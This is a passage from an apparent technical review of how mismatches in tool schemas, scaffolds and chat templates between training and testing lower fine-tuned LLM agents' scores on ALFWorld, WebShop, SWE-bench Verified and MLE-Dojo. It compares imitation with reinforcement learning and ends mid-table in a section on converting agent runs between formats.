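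Another way to separate form from skill is to accept malformed calls and measure how success changes. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, using a simulated environment with 2,748 tasks, whose tools they rewrote into as many as 32 equivalent schemas. They first rejected every call that broke the current schema, as a normal harness would. They then repeated the runs with software that translated such calls into the actions they stood for. The software changed nothing else, so any rise in success must come from form.

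The rise was largest in the schema that merged all of a domain's tools into one. With that schema, the Qwen3 models and the smaller Qwen2.5 models kept calling the old tools by name. The newer Qwen3.5 models and Gemma 4 12B made almost no errors of this kind.

These models had no extra training in the environment, so merged tools can be hard to use even without a mismatch. Across nine open models, merging all the tools lowered scores by a median of 19 points, while splitting them into smaller ones lowered scores only slightly. Kim and colleagues' v2.0 also merges tools, so their tests of the starting models are essential. Without those tests, the whole drop could have been due to the new tools being harder to use.

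Splitting a tool can also hurt performance if the model was trained on the unsplit version. Kim and colleagues repeated their experiment with the 3B model on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and replaced a general `Click` tool with five specialised ones. With GiGPO and a sparse scaffold, success fell from 54.7% to 33.5%, and the average run grew from 5.0 to 10.6 turns. With a richer scaffold, success fell only from 65.3% to 61.9%. The WebShop results cover only trained models, so they don't show whether the five tools are inherently harder to use.

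WebShop helps answer the objection that the rich scaffold's protection in the main experiment might come from leaked information. In ALFWorld, the simulator supplies the list of tools that would work, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this gives the agent information it would otherwise have to discover by laborious exploration. A scaffold for real software usually can't know in advance which command will succeed. In WebShop, however, both scaffolds listed the available actions, and the richer one added only the product options already selected, which the agent could have worked out from its own history. This small addition still made a large difference under GiGPO.

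### Renamed actions and training by imitation

Training on recorded runs is the more common way to fine-tune an agent. It shows the model only calls that the model did not make itself, so one might expect it to tie the model more closely to the wording of those calls than reinforcement learning does.

Researchers have tested this since at least early 2025 by rewording actions. *AgentRefine* (2025) describes four small changes to ALFWorld's commands, such as replacing "go to" with "move to" and "take Y from X" with "from X take Y", with the game adjusted to accept the new wording. A fifth test retrains the model without the ALFWorld data, so it measures something else. *AgentRM* (2025) uses the same changes but also revises the examples in the prompt, so the prompt demonstrates the new commands as well as instructing the model to use them.

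Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, extended the method to 16 environments and added models without such training for comparison. They replaced action names first with synonyms and then with meaningless symbols, while keeping a full description of what each action does. AgentLM-14B, a Llama 2 model that its developers had fine-tuned on recorded runs from the same benchmark, scored 61.2 on WebShop with the original names, 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with symbols.

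The synonyms hardly lowered the commercial models' scores. GPT-3.5 rose from 46 to 56.4, and GPT-5 mini fell from 36.2 to 34.2. With symbols, GPT-3.5 still scored 50.5, but GPT-5 mini fell to 1.25. Meaningless names can also make some models fail without this kind of fine-tuning, so the result with synonyms is the better evidence. The comparison with commercial models is also loose, because AgentLM was not fine-tuned from any of them.

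Gu and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by fine-tuning four open models themselves and testing each before and after. The table gives ALFWorld scores for two of the models.

| Model | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before | 46 | 47 | 52 |
| Qwen3-8B after | 51 | 36.5 | 37.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B before | 22.5 | 25 | 27 |
| Gemma 3 12B after | 46 | 31.5 | 13 |

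Training appears to have helped Qwen3-8B a little with the original names and hurt it with either set of new names. It more than doubled Gemma 3 12B's score with the original names, but only a small part of that gain remained with synonyms. Before training, both models did at least as well with the new names as with the original ones, so the new names were not an obstacle in themselves.

The same test can also rule out a mismatch. In a maze game, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 80 to 16 after training, even when the test used the action names from training. With new names, the scores were 28 and 24. Unfamiliar action names therefore did not cause the drop, and an evaluator would have to look for a fault in the data or the training.

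Two studies compare imitation with reinforcement learning. Liu, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each method on a single schema and tested it on eleven others. In a schema that groups functions by class, the starting model succeeded in 66% of tasks. Imitation lowered this to 40%, although it slightly improved the model's score in the training schema. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 66% to 71% and did not lower the model's score in any of the twelve schemas.

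That last result conflicts with the fall from 13.5 to 2.7 in Kim and colleagues' experiment. This may be because Qwen3-4B solved 77% of the tasks before training, so reinforcement learning could add little and changed its behaviour less, while their 7B model learned most of its skill during training, in one schema. This can't be the full explanation, since training with GiGPO improved the same model even more, and it still scored above its starting point in v2.0.

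Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on map queries and calculations, using imitation and reinforcement learning. They then changed other parts of the interface as well as the tool names. One test required call arguments under `args` or `parameters` instead of `arguments`, and in another the tools returned Markdown tables or raw logs instead of JSON. The model did worse under such changes after either kind of training. Imitation made it rely more on memorised names, while reinforcement learning made it better at following the tool descriptions but poor at recognising when a task had no solution. Together with the results from Qwen3-4B, this suggests that imitation carries the greater risk of a format mismatch, though Kim and colleagues' worst case shows that reinforcement learning does not always prevent one.

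### Information that the scaffold adds only after training

A scaffold change can also give the model more help than it had in training. Developers often make this kind of change because improving a scaffold is cheaper than retraining the model. Kim and colleagues trained models in the sparse scaffold and tested them in a richer one, keeping schema v1.0.

The 7B model trained with GRPO in the sparse scaffold gained nothing from switching to a richer one. It scored 55.6 in the sparse scaffold, 55.5 in the middle one and 55.4 in the rich one. Models trained in the middle and rich scaffolds scored 76.2 and 77.9, which is 20.7 and 22.5 points more than the sparse-trained model scored in those scaffolds. Before training, the starting model had gained 21.6 points when it moved from the sparse scaffold to the rich one. With GiGPO, the gaps were only 3.4 and 4.7 points, partly because the model trained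 in the sparse scaffold already scored 81.0.

Training in the sparse scaffold may have taught the model to act without the extra lines, so it made no use of them when they appeared. But the sparse scaffold may also have made the training itself worse. The starting 7B model solved 18.3% of the tasks that involve examining an object under a lamp. After GRPO in the sparse scaffold, it solved none, even when the test scaffold became richer, whereas models trained with more information solved 86%. In their conference abstract, Kim and colleagues go further and call a harness a prerequisite for training the smaller model at all, but their full results are more mixed. In the sparse scaffold, the 3B model learned from the full training set and from the easy tasks alone, but it learned from the medium-difficulty tasks alone only in the two richer scaffolds. It learned nothing from the hardest tasks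 alone in any scaffold. Only part of the 20-point gap is therefore evidence of a mismatch, since the rest is skill that the model never acquired.

Kim and colleagues took the 3B model trained in the sparse scaffold and trained it in the richer scaffolds for another 100 steps, a fifth as many as in the original training.

| Training | Test scaffold | No adaptation | 100 more steps | Same scaffold from the start |
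|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Middle | 57.5 | 58.2 | 61.7 |
| GRPO | Rich | 59.6 | 63.3 | 69.7 |
| GiGPO | Middle | 69.3 | 71.5 | 83.2 |
| GiGPO | Rich | 67.6 | 75.9 | 82.1 |

With GiGPO, the 100 extra steps closed 57% of the gap in the rich scaffold but only 16% in the middle one. They should have closed more if the model had only needed to get used to a new layout. Kim and colleagues conclude that developers should choose the scaffold before training. Evaluators can also conclude that a model isn't necessarily incapable just because brief adaptation fails to restore its score, since in all four rows the same starting model did better when trained with the right scaffold from the start.

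Memory modules can cause the same problem. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpec*, used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as a courier in a simulated city, scored by profit per hour. They then added modules that the model had not had in training. One combination, which had the model reason before each action and gave it a store of past events and lessons, raised the untrained model's hourly profit from −3.07 to 2.90 but lowered the trained model's from 5.80 to 4.03. Two other combinations of reasoning and structured memory also lowered the trained model's profit.

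One module added after training, which has several agents reason about each decision, still raised the trained model's profit to 7.87. The trained model also earned more than the untrained one in every configuration, so the mismatch reduced the benefit of the modules but did not remove the benefit of training.

Chen and colleagues also trained a model that had to summarise its history every eight actions. This model did gain from the memory modules, scoring 7.07 with the store of events and 8.27 with another kind of memory, compared with 5.48 without either. They think it had learned to act on condensed records of the past. Differences this small, from one small model on one benchmark, are weak evidence by themselves, but they agree with Kim and colleagues' findings.

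### Templates and prompts that vary only at test

A score that depends on the test format does not always indicate a training mismatch. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measures how changing several parts of the harness for BFCL, the function-calling benchmark, affects released models without further training.

Some researchers put the whole conversation into a single user message instead of using the model's own chat template, which gives each message its own turn. On multi-turn tasks, three Qwen models scored about 6 to 8 points higher with their own template. Deleting the reasoning from earlier turns lowered the two Qwen3 models' scores by about 3 to 5 points. The random seed alone could shift a multi-turn score by up to about 3 points. The developers presumably trained these models with the official template, so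 the first result is consistent with a mismatch between training and evaluation formats. But one long message may also be harder for any model to process, and there is no version of these models without the developers' training to use as a control.

The system prompt had the largest effect. Adding a few instructions about multi-turn work raised Qwen3-4B's score from 22.7 to 37.2, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 39.4. Someone who compared only the first and last scores would credit training with a gain of 16.7 points, although the prompt accounted for 14.5 of them. Changing the interface can therefore make fine-tuning look much better than it was, as well as much worse.

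Liu, Qian and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on either 700 single-turn or 700 multi-turn examples, keeping the rest of the training the same. They used the official template for both training and testing. The multi-turn score fell from 22.7 to 20.2 with single-turn data and to 15.9 with multi-turn data. The template can't explain these drops because it didn't change. The researchers suspect that errors accumulate in multi-turn trajectories and make them a noisy training signal. If so, the problem would be inadequate training.

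### Larger models

These experiments hold the weights, tasks and scorer fixed, and the best of them also test the starting model. When a new interface lowers a trained model's score by 50 points but doesn't lower the starting model's, the cause must be a mismatch between the training and the new interface. This is strong evidence that a model can have a skill and still score low, at least for the models concerned. Kim and colleagues limit their conclusions to small and medium-sized open models trained for narrow tasks. Their experiments took about 1,800 GPU-hours, and a much larger model would have needed far more.

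Size alone does not seem to protect a model from changes to the interface. When Gu and colleagues replaced action names with synonyms in a database task, the score of the fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter AgentLM fell from 42 to 2, while the scores of the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions did not drop. But AgentLM is based on Llama 2, which is several generations old, and newer models are better at following an unfamiliar schema.

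The models that Liu, Tan and colleagues tested without further training included two recent commercial ones, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash. Success still varied by 32 points for each of them across equivalent schemas, so both are sensitive to the interface. The study didn't test how they would behave after fine-tuning on thousands of runs in a single format. That training might leave their general ability to read tool descriptions intact, or it might replace that ability with a habit, as it appears to have done in Qwen3-8B.

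None of these studies trained a current frontier model in one interface and tested it in another. Most of their tasks are also short and simple compared with repairing a large codebase. The 59-point loss therefore can't be used to correct another model's score, but it does show that a mismatch can hide nearly everything a model has learned.

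## The same fine-tuned model tested under several scaffolds

The experiments with household chores and online shopping changed only parts of the interface. A developer who downloads a fine-tuned coding model may run it in a different scaffold, which changes the instructions, tools, call syntax, observations, context handling and order of work all at once. Testing one model in several scaffolds shows how much performance it can lose in realistic use, but makes it harder to tell which difference caused the loss.

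### Four coding models in four scaffolds

Thangarajah and colleagues tested four released coding models, and the two starting models they were fine-tuned from, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. To run other developers' models in Claude Code, they left the scaffold unchanged and added a layer that translates each request and response between the scaffold's format and the model's. Every run had a limit of 100 turns. The table gives the percentage of tasks resolved, with the starting models in italics. A dagger marks a published score that the researchers did not measure.

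| Model | OpenHands | mini-swe-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen3-32B* | 29.0 | 8.0 | 18.4 | 23.2 |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | 52.6† | 37.6 | 8.4 | 44.2 |
| SERA-32B | 54.2† | 26.4 | 35.8 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 | 50.5† | 15.6 | 26.2 | 50.8 |
| *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507* | 25.2† | 14.0 | 27.6 | 26.8 |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | 49.7† | 20.4 | 35.8 | 46.0 |

SWE-Lego, SERA and Nex-N1 were fine-tuned from Qwen3-32B, and the Nebius model was fine-tuned from the 30-billion-parameter starting model. The demonstrations for SWE-Lego and the Nebius model came from OpenHands. SERA's came from SWE-agent, and Nex-N1's were in a mixture of formats.

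In the OpenHands column, the four fine-tuned models are within 4.5 points of each other. In the other columns they are much further apart, and their order changes. Nex-N1 is the best of the four in Claude Code and the worst in mini-swe-agent, where SWE-Lego is the best. A ranking from one scaffold is therefore a poor guide to the ranking in another.

All but one of the fine-tuned scores are higher than the starting model's score in the same scaffold. The exception is SWE-Lego, which resolved 8.4% of tasks in OpenCode, compared with 18.4% for its starting model. Fine-tuning usually improved scores by less in an unfamiliar scaffold. The Nebius model, for example, scored 6.4 points more than its starting model in mini-swe-agent, compared with 24.5 points more in OpenHands.

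### Unreadable calls and gradual losses

According to Thangarajah and colleagues, SWE-Lego scored 8.4% in OpenCode (42 of 500 tasks) because OpenCode's parser can't read the format of the model's calls. They report that most of the runs contained no readable action, so the model resolved those 42 tasks in fewer than 250 runs in which it could act, a success rate of at least 17% in those runs. The true rate may be much higher, because "most" could mean 60% of the runs or 90%. The score is therefore a poor measure of how well the model repairs code in OpenCode.

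Developers can often fix this kind of failure without changing the model's weights. *SWE-Lego*'s calls were readable in the other scaffolds, so a parser for its syntax might recover much of the lost score. *HarnessX* (2026) describes a similar repair for Qwen3.5 on ALFWorld, using software that finds missed tool calls in the model's reasoning text and sends them to the environment. This software, together with changes to the prompt and the execution limits, raised the success rate by 44 points.

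A scaffold that corrects bad calls can also hide them during the collection of demonstrations. Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Lego* that the model generating their demonstrations often made mistakes in file-editor calls, such as giving a line range as a string instead of a list of integers. They added code that corrected these calls so that runs could continue, and the average run became about four turns shorter. They also excluded failed steps from the training loss, but they found those steps by searching for error messages, which a corrected call doesn't produce. If the demonstrations kept the calls as the model first wrote them, SWE-Lego may have learned mistakes that a stricter scaffold rejects. Such mistakes are unlikely to explain whole runs without a readable action, though they could waste some turns elsewhere.

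The Nebius model's scores look different. They fall from 49.7 in OpenHands to 46.0, 35.8 and finally 20.4 in mini-swe-agent, and Thangarajah and colleagues report no parser failure in any of these scaffolds. Its starting model also did worse in mini-swe-agent, losing 11.2 points. Applying the formula from the ALFWorld experiments gives

$$(49.7 - 20.4) - (25.2 - 14.0) = 18.1$$

so about 18 of the 29 points are beyond what the starting model lost. No single repair is likely to recover them. In mini-swe-agent, the model has to view and edit files with shell commands instead of dedicated tools, read differently formatted results, and finish in a different way. Each of these changes could lead to worse actions even if every call were valid.

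Sometimes the harness breaks. Thangarajah and colleagues also tried OpenAI's Codex CLI. Their translation layer reported success on every request, but Codex CLI stopped responding after 10 to 18 exchanges and never produced a patch. They excluded these runs, since scoring them would have given the model 0% for a reason unrelated to its ability.

### How much of the spread comes from fine-tuning

Thangarajah and colleagues argue that fine-tuning causes the differences between scaffolds, because each starting model's scores vary less than those of any fine-tuned model. The table as it stands does show less variation for the starting models when measured in points. Qwen3-32B's scores span 21.0 points and the 30B starting model's span 13.6, while the spans for the fine-tuned models range from 27.8 to 44.2.

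The starting models' scores also vary a lot between scaffolds. Qwen3-32B resolved 3.6 times as many tasks in OpenHands as in mini-swe-agent, while SERA's best score is only 2.1 times its worst and Nex-N1's is 3.3 times. Comparing scores in percentage points favours the argument for a format mismatch, because a model that resolves 29% of tasks cannot lose more than 29 points. If a scaffold reduced every model's success by the same proportion, better models would lose more points even without a format mismatch.

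Each model's gain over its starting model in each scaffold is a useful measure, because a mismatch should make this gain smaller outside the training scaffold.

| Gain over starting model (points) | OpenHands | mini-swe-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | 23.6 | 29.6 | −10.0 | 21.0 |
| SERA-32B | 25.2 | 18.4 | 17.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 | 21.5 | 7.6 | 7.8 | 27.6 |
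| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | 24.5 | 6.4 | 8.2 | 19.2 |

The Nebius model fits this prediction well, but SWE-Lego fits it only in OpenCode, where its calls were unreadable. SWE-Lego's demonstrations came from OpenHands, yet it gained more over Qwen3-32B in mini-swe-agent, which has little in common with OpenHands. Its score fell from 52.6 in OpenHands to 37.6 in mini-swe-agent, but this doesn't point to a mismatch, because Qwen3-32B's score fell further, from 29.0 to 8.0.

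These gains depend on the accuracy of the OpenHands column, in which five of the six figures come from other publications. The exception is Qwen3-32B's 29.0, for which Tao and colleagues give 23.2 in the same scaffold. With their figure, SWE-Lego's gain in OpenHands rises from 23.6 to 29.4 points, and the part of the gain that disappears in Claude Code rises from 2.6 to 8.4. The 5.8-point difference between the two published scores for the starting model is therefore larger than the 2.6-point loss calculated with the first score.

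Other details of a test can have effects of similar size. SWE-Lego scored 52.6 when Tao and colleagues hid the part of each project's Git history that contains the real fix, and 57.6 when the agent could look it up. A published score is comparable with a new one only if both runs handled the history the same way.

SERA's 54.2 probably isn't an OpenHands score, because Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, generated all their demonstrations in SWE-agent and describe their SWE-bench runs as ending with that scaffold's submission action. The test also allowed a context of 64,000 tokens, although the model trained on at most 32,768. With a 32,000-token limit, it scored 49.5. Context length alone can matter even more for other models. In their tests, Devstral-Small-2 rose from 50.0 to 59.1 when the limit doubled.

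Without the 54.2, SERA's scores span 9.4 points across the remaining three scaffolds. Qwen3-32B's span 15.2 points across the same three, so the fine-tuned model varies less than its starting model. SERA may still improve less on Qwen3-32B outside SWE-agent. Shen and colleagues list Qwen3-32B at 24.4 with the shorter context, so SERA gains about 25 points in their set-up, compared with 10 to 18 points in the three unfamiliar scaffolds.

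Another model in the same study provides better evidence for the role of fine-tuning. Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, a model trained for coding, scored 42.8 in Claude Code, 46.0 in OpenCode and 35.4 in mini-swe-agent. The Nebius model is about the same size and did slightly better in Claude Code, but its scores across these three scaffolds span 25.6 points, compared with 10.6 for Qwen3-Coder. A model can therefore resolve more than 40% of tasks in one scaffold without losing most of its success in another. The two models differ in much of their training, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the scaffold used to collect training data, but it avoids comparing a strong model with a weak one.

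Fine-tuning on OpenHands trajectories probably made the Nebius model more dependent on its scaffold. For SWE-Lego, the table is evidence only of a syntax mismatch with OpenCode. With 500 tasks, each score has a sampling error of up to about 2 points, so the smaller differences between gains could easily be noise.

### Planning conventions as an explanation

Thangarajah and colleagues think much of the loss comes from differences in planning. They distinguish explicit planning, in which the model writes out a plan before acting, from implicit planning, which covers how the model divides its work into steps, when it stops exploring, how it orders its tool calls and what it does after a failure. Claude Code and OpenCode have a separate phase for explicit planning, OpenHands spreads planning through the run, and mini-swe-agent has no planning structure. If they are right, fine-tuning in one scaffold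 teaches the model a way of planning that fits badly with another scaffold.

They argue partly by elimination. All four scaffolds repeat the same cycle of action and observation, so a model that can work in one should be able to work in the others. If it fails in the others, fine-tuning must have taught it some skill in a scaffold-specific way, and planning is the most visible difference between the scaffolds. They also cite *Evaluating Plan Compliance in Autonomous Programming Agents* (2026), which analyzed 16,991 agent runs and found that plan quality and adherence to the plan were the main drivers of success.

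But fine-tuning also teaches a model to use particular tools, write calls in a particular syntax and read observations in a particular layout. The scaffolds differ in these ways too, so ruling out a lack of capability still leaves possible explanations besides planning.

Thangarajah and colleagues measured the effect of planning by changing the source of the plan while keeping the scaffold and the repair model fixed. Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B made the repairs in Claude Code. In most conditions, either it or a stronger model first explored the project for up to 500 turns and wrote a plan without changing any code. Qwen3-Coder then had 100 turns to make the repair, the same number it had without a plan.

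| Source of the plan | Tasks resolved (%) |
|---|---|
| No plan | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B itself | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 49.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.2 or 56.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8 |

Opus has two scores, one with Claude Code allowed to hand some of the planning work to other models and one without. Sonnet's plans helped more than Opus's, although Opus is the stronger model overall. Thangarajah and colleagues suggest that Opus's plans may require more skill than a 30B model has, or that Sonnet's may suit Claude Code better.

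A gain of 15 points shows that a good plan helps, but not that planning conventions cause the losses between scaffolds. A planner with 500 turns to explore the project can find the faulty function and diagnose the fault, so its plan gives the smaller model much of the solution as well as the steps to follow. The smaller model's gain from its own plans, 5.4 points, is a better estimate of what a planning step adds without a stronger model's diagnosis, though it still includes the benefit of extra exploration.

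The experiment also used only one scaffold and a model that wasn't among the four that lost points. If Sonnet's plans added 15 points in every scaffold, the differences between scaffolds would stay the same. Plans would have to help a fine-tuned model more in an unfamiliar scaffold than in the one it was trained in to support the explanation.

Eleven of the scores in the other three scaffolds are lower than the same model's score in OpenHands. The 15-point gain is larger than three of these drops, equal to one and smaller than seven, though Thangarajah and colleagues describe it as larger than the losses they observed. Even if the gain were larger than every drop, the remedy could be unrelated to what caused them.

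The researchers gave a planning step to two of the models in the main table. When the Nebius model wrote its own plan, its score rose by 2.4 points in Claude Code and 2.2 in OpenCode. Nex-N1 gained 2.0 and 1.8. These gains recover little of the larger drops. Nex-N1 scored 24.3 points lower in OpenCode than in OpenHands, and planning recovered 1.8 of those points.

Nex-N1's other scores also fit the explanation poorly. The model scored 50.8 in Claude Code and 26.2 in OpenCode, the two scaffolds with a planning phase. Since both have one, its presence can't account for the gap. Implicit planning still could, but the term covers so much of an agent's behaviour that almost any unexplained loss could be attributed to it.

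Thangarajah and colleagues acknowledge most of this uncertainty. In their comparison, planning changes along with tool schemas, parsers, turn management and context handling, and they leave varying these one at a time to future work. They also tested the idea through the training data by fine-tuning a model on runs that include plans. The supplied plans alone make it plausible that planning contributed to the losses, but they don't provide a good estimate of how much.

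### Imitation and reinforcement learning in unfamiliar scaffolds

SWE-Lego and SERA were trained only by imitation. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares imitation with reinforcement learning, starting both from the same Qwen3 models. The agents had to build models for Kaggle competitions and submit a file of predictions.

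For imitation learning, the researchers used runs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had produced on 60 tasks. Reinforcement learning on the original competitions would have been too slow, because the agent's code took more than three minutes to run on average. So they turned the 60 tasks into 848 synthetic ones, most with fewer than 150 data samples, which cut the average run time to about 14 seconds. They trained the models on these tasks with GRPO, using a simple scaffold that alternates between reasoning, running Python and reading the result.

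The team then tested the models on MLE-Dojo, a set of 62 other competitions, in two scaffolds not used in the reinforcement learning. MLE-Agent is the benchmark's own scaffold, and AIDE repeatedly revises a machine-learning script. A submission is valid if the scorer can read it. The rank score compares the submission with the human entries, and higher is better.

| Model | Training | Valid, MLE-Agent (%) | Rank score, MLE-Agent | Valid, AIDE (%) | Rank score, AIDE |
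|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | None | 27.4 | 9.6 | 74.2 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | Imitation | 3.2 | 0.7 | 62.9 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | Reinforcement | 40.3 | 12.6 | 75.8 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | None | 71.0 | 29.1 | 59.7 | 26.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Imitation | 17.7 | 7.3 | 66.1 | 28.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | Reinforcement | 83.9 | 38.6 | 77.4 | 28.7 |

Imitation training lowered the 30B model's rate of valid submissions in MLE-Agent from 71.0% to 17.7%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 83.9%. In AIDE, the imitation-trained model did slightly better than its starting model on the same competitions. It could therefore still complete these tasks, and the drop depends on the combination of its training and MLE-Agent.

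The rank scores suggest that the collapse was mostly a failure to submit. If a missing submission counts as zero, dividing the rank score by the share of valid submissions gives the average score for submissions the scorer could read. That average is about 41 for both the starting model and the imitation-trained one. The imitation-trained model's average comes from only 11 competitions, which may have been easier, but there is no sign that its solutions became worse when it did submit.

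The reason the model failed to submit is less clear. A valid submission requires more than a valid tool call, since the code also has to run and write the right kind of file within MLE-Agent's limit of 15 steps. A model that had learned from Claude to work in smaller stages could run out of steps even with perfect syntax.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because one model saw demonstrations for 60 tasks and the other practised on 848 with reinforcement learning. The reward gave 0.3 out of a possible 1.0 for producing a valid submission, so reinforcement learning trained the model directly on the measure where it later did best. But in AIDE, the 30B model won medals in 13.6% of the 22 competitions in MLE-Bench's easy set both before and after reinforcement learning.

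The scaffold also had a large effect on Qwen3-14B before any agentic fine-tuning. The starting model made a valid submission in 74.2% of competitions in AIDE but only 27.4% in MLE-Agent. This gap is wider than any Thangarajah and colleagues found, even among their fine-tuned models. Someone who tested only the imitation-trained version might have attributed the whole difference between scaffolds to fine-tuning.

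Zhou and colleagues conclude that models trained by imitation are brittle outside their scaffold and that reinforcement learning generalises. The second conclusion needs qualifying, because a model trained with reinforcement learning on ALFWorld fell from 55.6% to 2.7% success when the tool schema changed. The results may differ because the new interface changed more of the agent's work in ALFWorld. In a Kaggle task, the agent mainly produces a Python script, and Python is the same in every scaffold. In ALFWorld, the agent worked entirely through tool calls, and the new schema changed almost all of them.

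The amount of training may matter too. Zhou and colleagues ran reinforcement learning for 100 steps, a fifth as many as in the ALFWorld experiment, and their 30B model could already make valid submissions in most competitions. It therefore had less to learn about the form of its actions and fewer steps in which to specialize in one form. The 14B model is a partial counterexample, because it started at only 27.4% in MLE-Agent and still improved.

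### Longer training in one scaffold

Zhou and colleagues' imitation data covered only 60 tasks, so more data might teach a model the skill independently of the scaffold. The Qwen Team tested this during mid-training, a large-scale training stage between pretraining and instruction tuning. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* plots scores on SWE-bench Verified and a multilingual version of it against the number of training tokens, for models trained on trajectories from a single scaffold.

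More tokens consistently improved the score within the same scaffold, but transfer to other scaffolds remained limited. Evaluators who see a steady rise in the training scaffold may therefore learn little about the score in the test scaffold, and the gap between the two scores can grow as training continues.

Training on SWE-agent trajectories also transferred moderately well to OpenHands, but training on OpenHands trajectories helped little in SWE-agent. The Qwen Team attributes this to OpenHands being more specialised for software engineering, so that a model learns habits there that are less useful elsewhere. The difference between two scaffolds is the same in both directions, so it can't explain the asymmetry by itself. An evaluator who has to collect demonstrations before knowing the test scaffold might do better to collect them in a general scaffold, though these results come from only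 one pair.

The final Qwen3-Coder-Next model was trained on trajectories from six scaffolds, including SWE-agent, mini-swe-agent and OpenHands. On SWE-bench Verified, it scored 70.6, 71.1 and 71.3 in these three, so one set of weights can work equally well in different scaffolds, at least when all of them were in its training data. Its scores differed more on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where it scored 36.2 in the JSON version of Terminus and 25.8 in Qwen Code, although it had trained on trajectories from both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored lower in Qwen Code, dropping from 51.7 to 37.1. Since models from different developers lost a similar number of points, Terminus probably suits these tasks better, which is a likelier explanation than a mismatch with the training data.

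## Experiments that change the format of the training data

An evaluator testing somebody else's model has to accept the formats its developers trained it on, but one who does the fine-tuning can change the data by rendering the same runs in many formats, converting runs from other scaffolds, or recording new runs in the test scaffold. These options require very different amounts of resources, and each leaves a different part of the mismatch in place.

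### Training on many templates

Rendering existing runs in new formats takes the least work because software does it and no agent has to repeat a run. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, whose model scored almost the same in three scaffolds, measures the effect of rendering directly. The experiment kept the amount of data and the training recipe the same and varied only the number of chat templates used to write the tool definitions, calls and results. The score on SWE-bench Verified rose with the number of templates.

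The total amount of data is fixed, so each added template leaves fewer examples for the others, and extra data can't explain the rise. The Qwen Team thinks the model stops memorising one output structure and learns to use tools in any format. But a larger set of templates is also more likely to include one close to the test's, so the model may simply benefit from a better match. Testing with a template absent from all the training sets would distinguish between the two explanations.

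The team also built a benchmark that checks only whether a model writes tool calls in the exact format a coding environment requires. Across five environments, the team's own model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, used the correct format in an average of 92.7% of cases. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 93.7% and GPT-5.2 scored 49.3%, although GPT-5.2 is strong at programming. The team identifies the environments only by number, so it is unclear how many of their formats were new to Qwen3-Coder-Next.

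Terminal-Bench isolates the effect of syntax better, because the Terminus scaffold has an XML version and a JSON version. Qwen3-Coder-Next scored 34.2 with XML and 36.2 with JSON. Switching from XML to JSON moved GLM-4.7 from 44.9 to 37.1 and Kimi-K2.5 from 38.8 to 49.4. Qwen3-Coder-Next lost more when the whole scaffold changed, scoring 30.9 in Claude Code and, as described earlier, even less in Qwen Code. Part of that loss probably comes from the scaffolds themselves, but changing the syntax seems to lower this model's score less than changing the scaffold.

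Thangarajah and colleagues argue that varied training data does not close the performance gap between scaffolds. They cite Nex-N1, a model trained on runs in many formats that still did much worse in OpenCode and mini-swe-agent than in Claude Code.

The two findings are compatible if Nex-N1's data varied mostly in how the runs were written down. Suppose a recorded run opens a file with `view_file`, changes it with an editing tool and finishes with a submission tool. Rendering this run in 21 templates produces the same sequence of actions in 21 formats. None of them shows an agent editing a file with shell commands, which it has to do in mini-swe-agent. A model trained on all 21 might write a valid `bash` call every time and still choose poor commands. More templates should therefore raise $v$, the chance that the harness accepts a call, but they give the model little practice that would raise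 $g$, the chance that an accepted call is right.

This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it on Nex-N1. Measuring its valid-call rates in OpenCode and mini-swe-agent would help test it. High rates would mean that the losses come from the choice of actions, while low rates would mean that even the syntax did not carry over. The amount of training may also matter. Qwen3-Coder-Next had a mid-training stage of trillions of tokens that included runs from six scaffolds, so its training data covered different ways of working as well as different templates.

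An evaluator usually has far less data. Dividing 576 runs among 21 templates leaves about 27 runs for each. Rendering every run in every template avoids this, but it multiplies the computation and repeats the same 576 solutions. An evaluator who already knows the test harness needs only that harness's template. Training on several templates is more useful when other people will choose the harness later.

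### Converting runs from other scaffolds

A template can't turn a call to one tool into a call to another. Song, Ramaneti and colleagues (2025) address this in *Agent Data Protocol* with a common representation for agent runs. They converted 13 public datasets, about 1.3 million runs in total, to this representation and then to the formats of SWE-agent, OpenHands and AgentLab, a scaffold for web browsing.

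The protocol stores a run as an alternating sequence of actions and observations. It has three types of action:

- An API action contains the name of a function and its arguments.
- A code action contains a piece of code and the name of its programming language.
- A message action contains text for the user.

API and code actions can also include a description, which contains the agent's reasoning. A text observation contains text and records whether it came from the user or the environment. A web observation contains a page's HTML, URL and accessibility tree (an outline of its elements), the browser window size, and sometimes a screenshot.

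The conversion uses one script per dataset to translate the original records into the protocol, and one script per scaffold to translate the protocol into training text, add that scaffold's system prompt and manage the context. Song and colleagues give the example of an ordinary chat about a statistics program, which the scripts convert into an OpenHands run.

| Original chat | Protocol | OpenHands training text |
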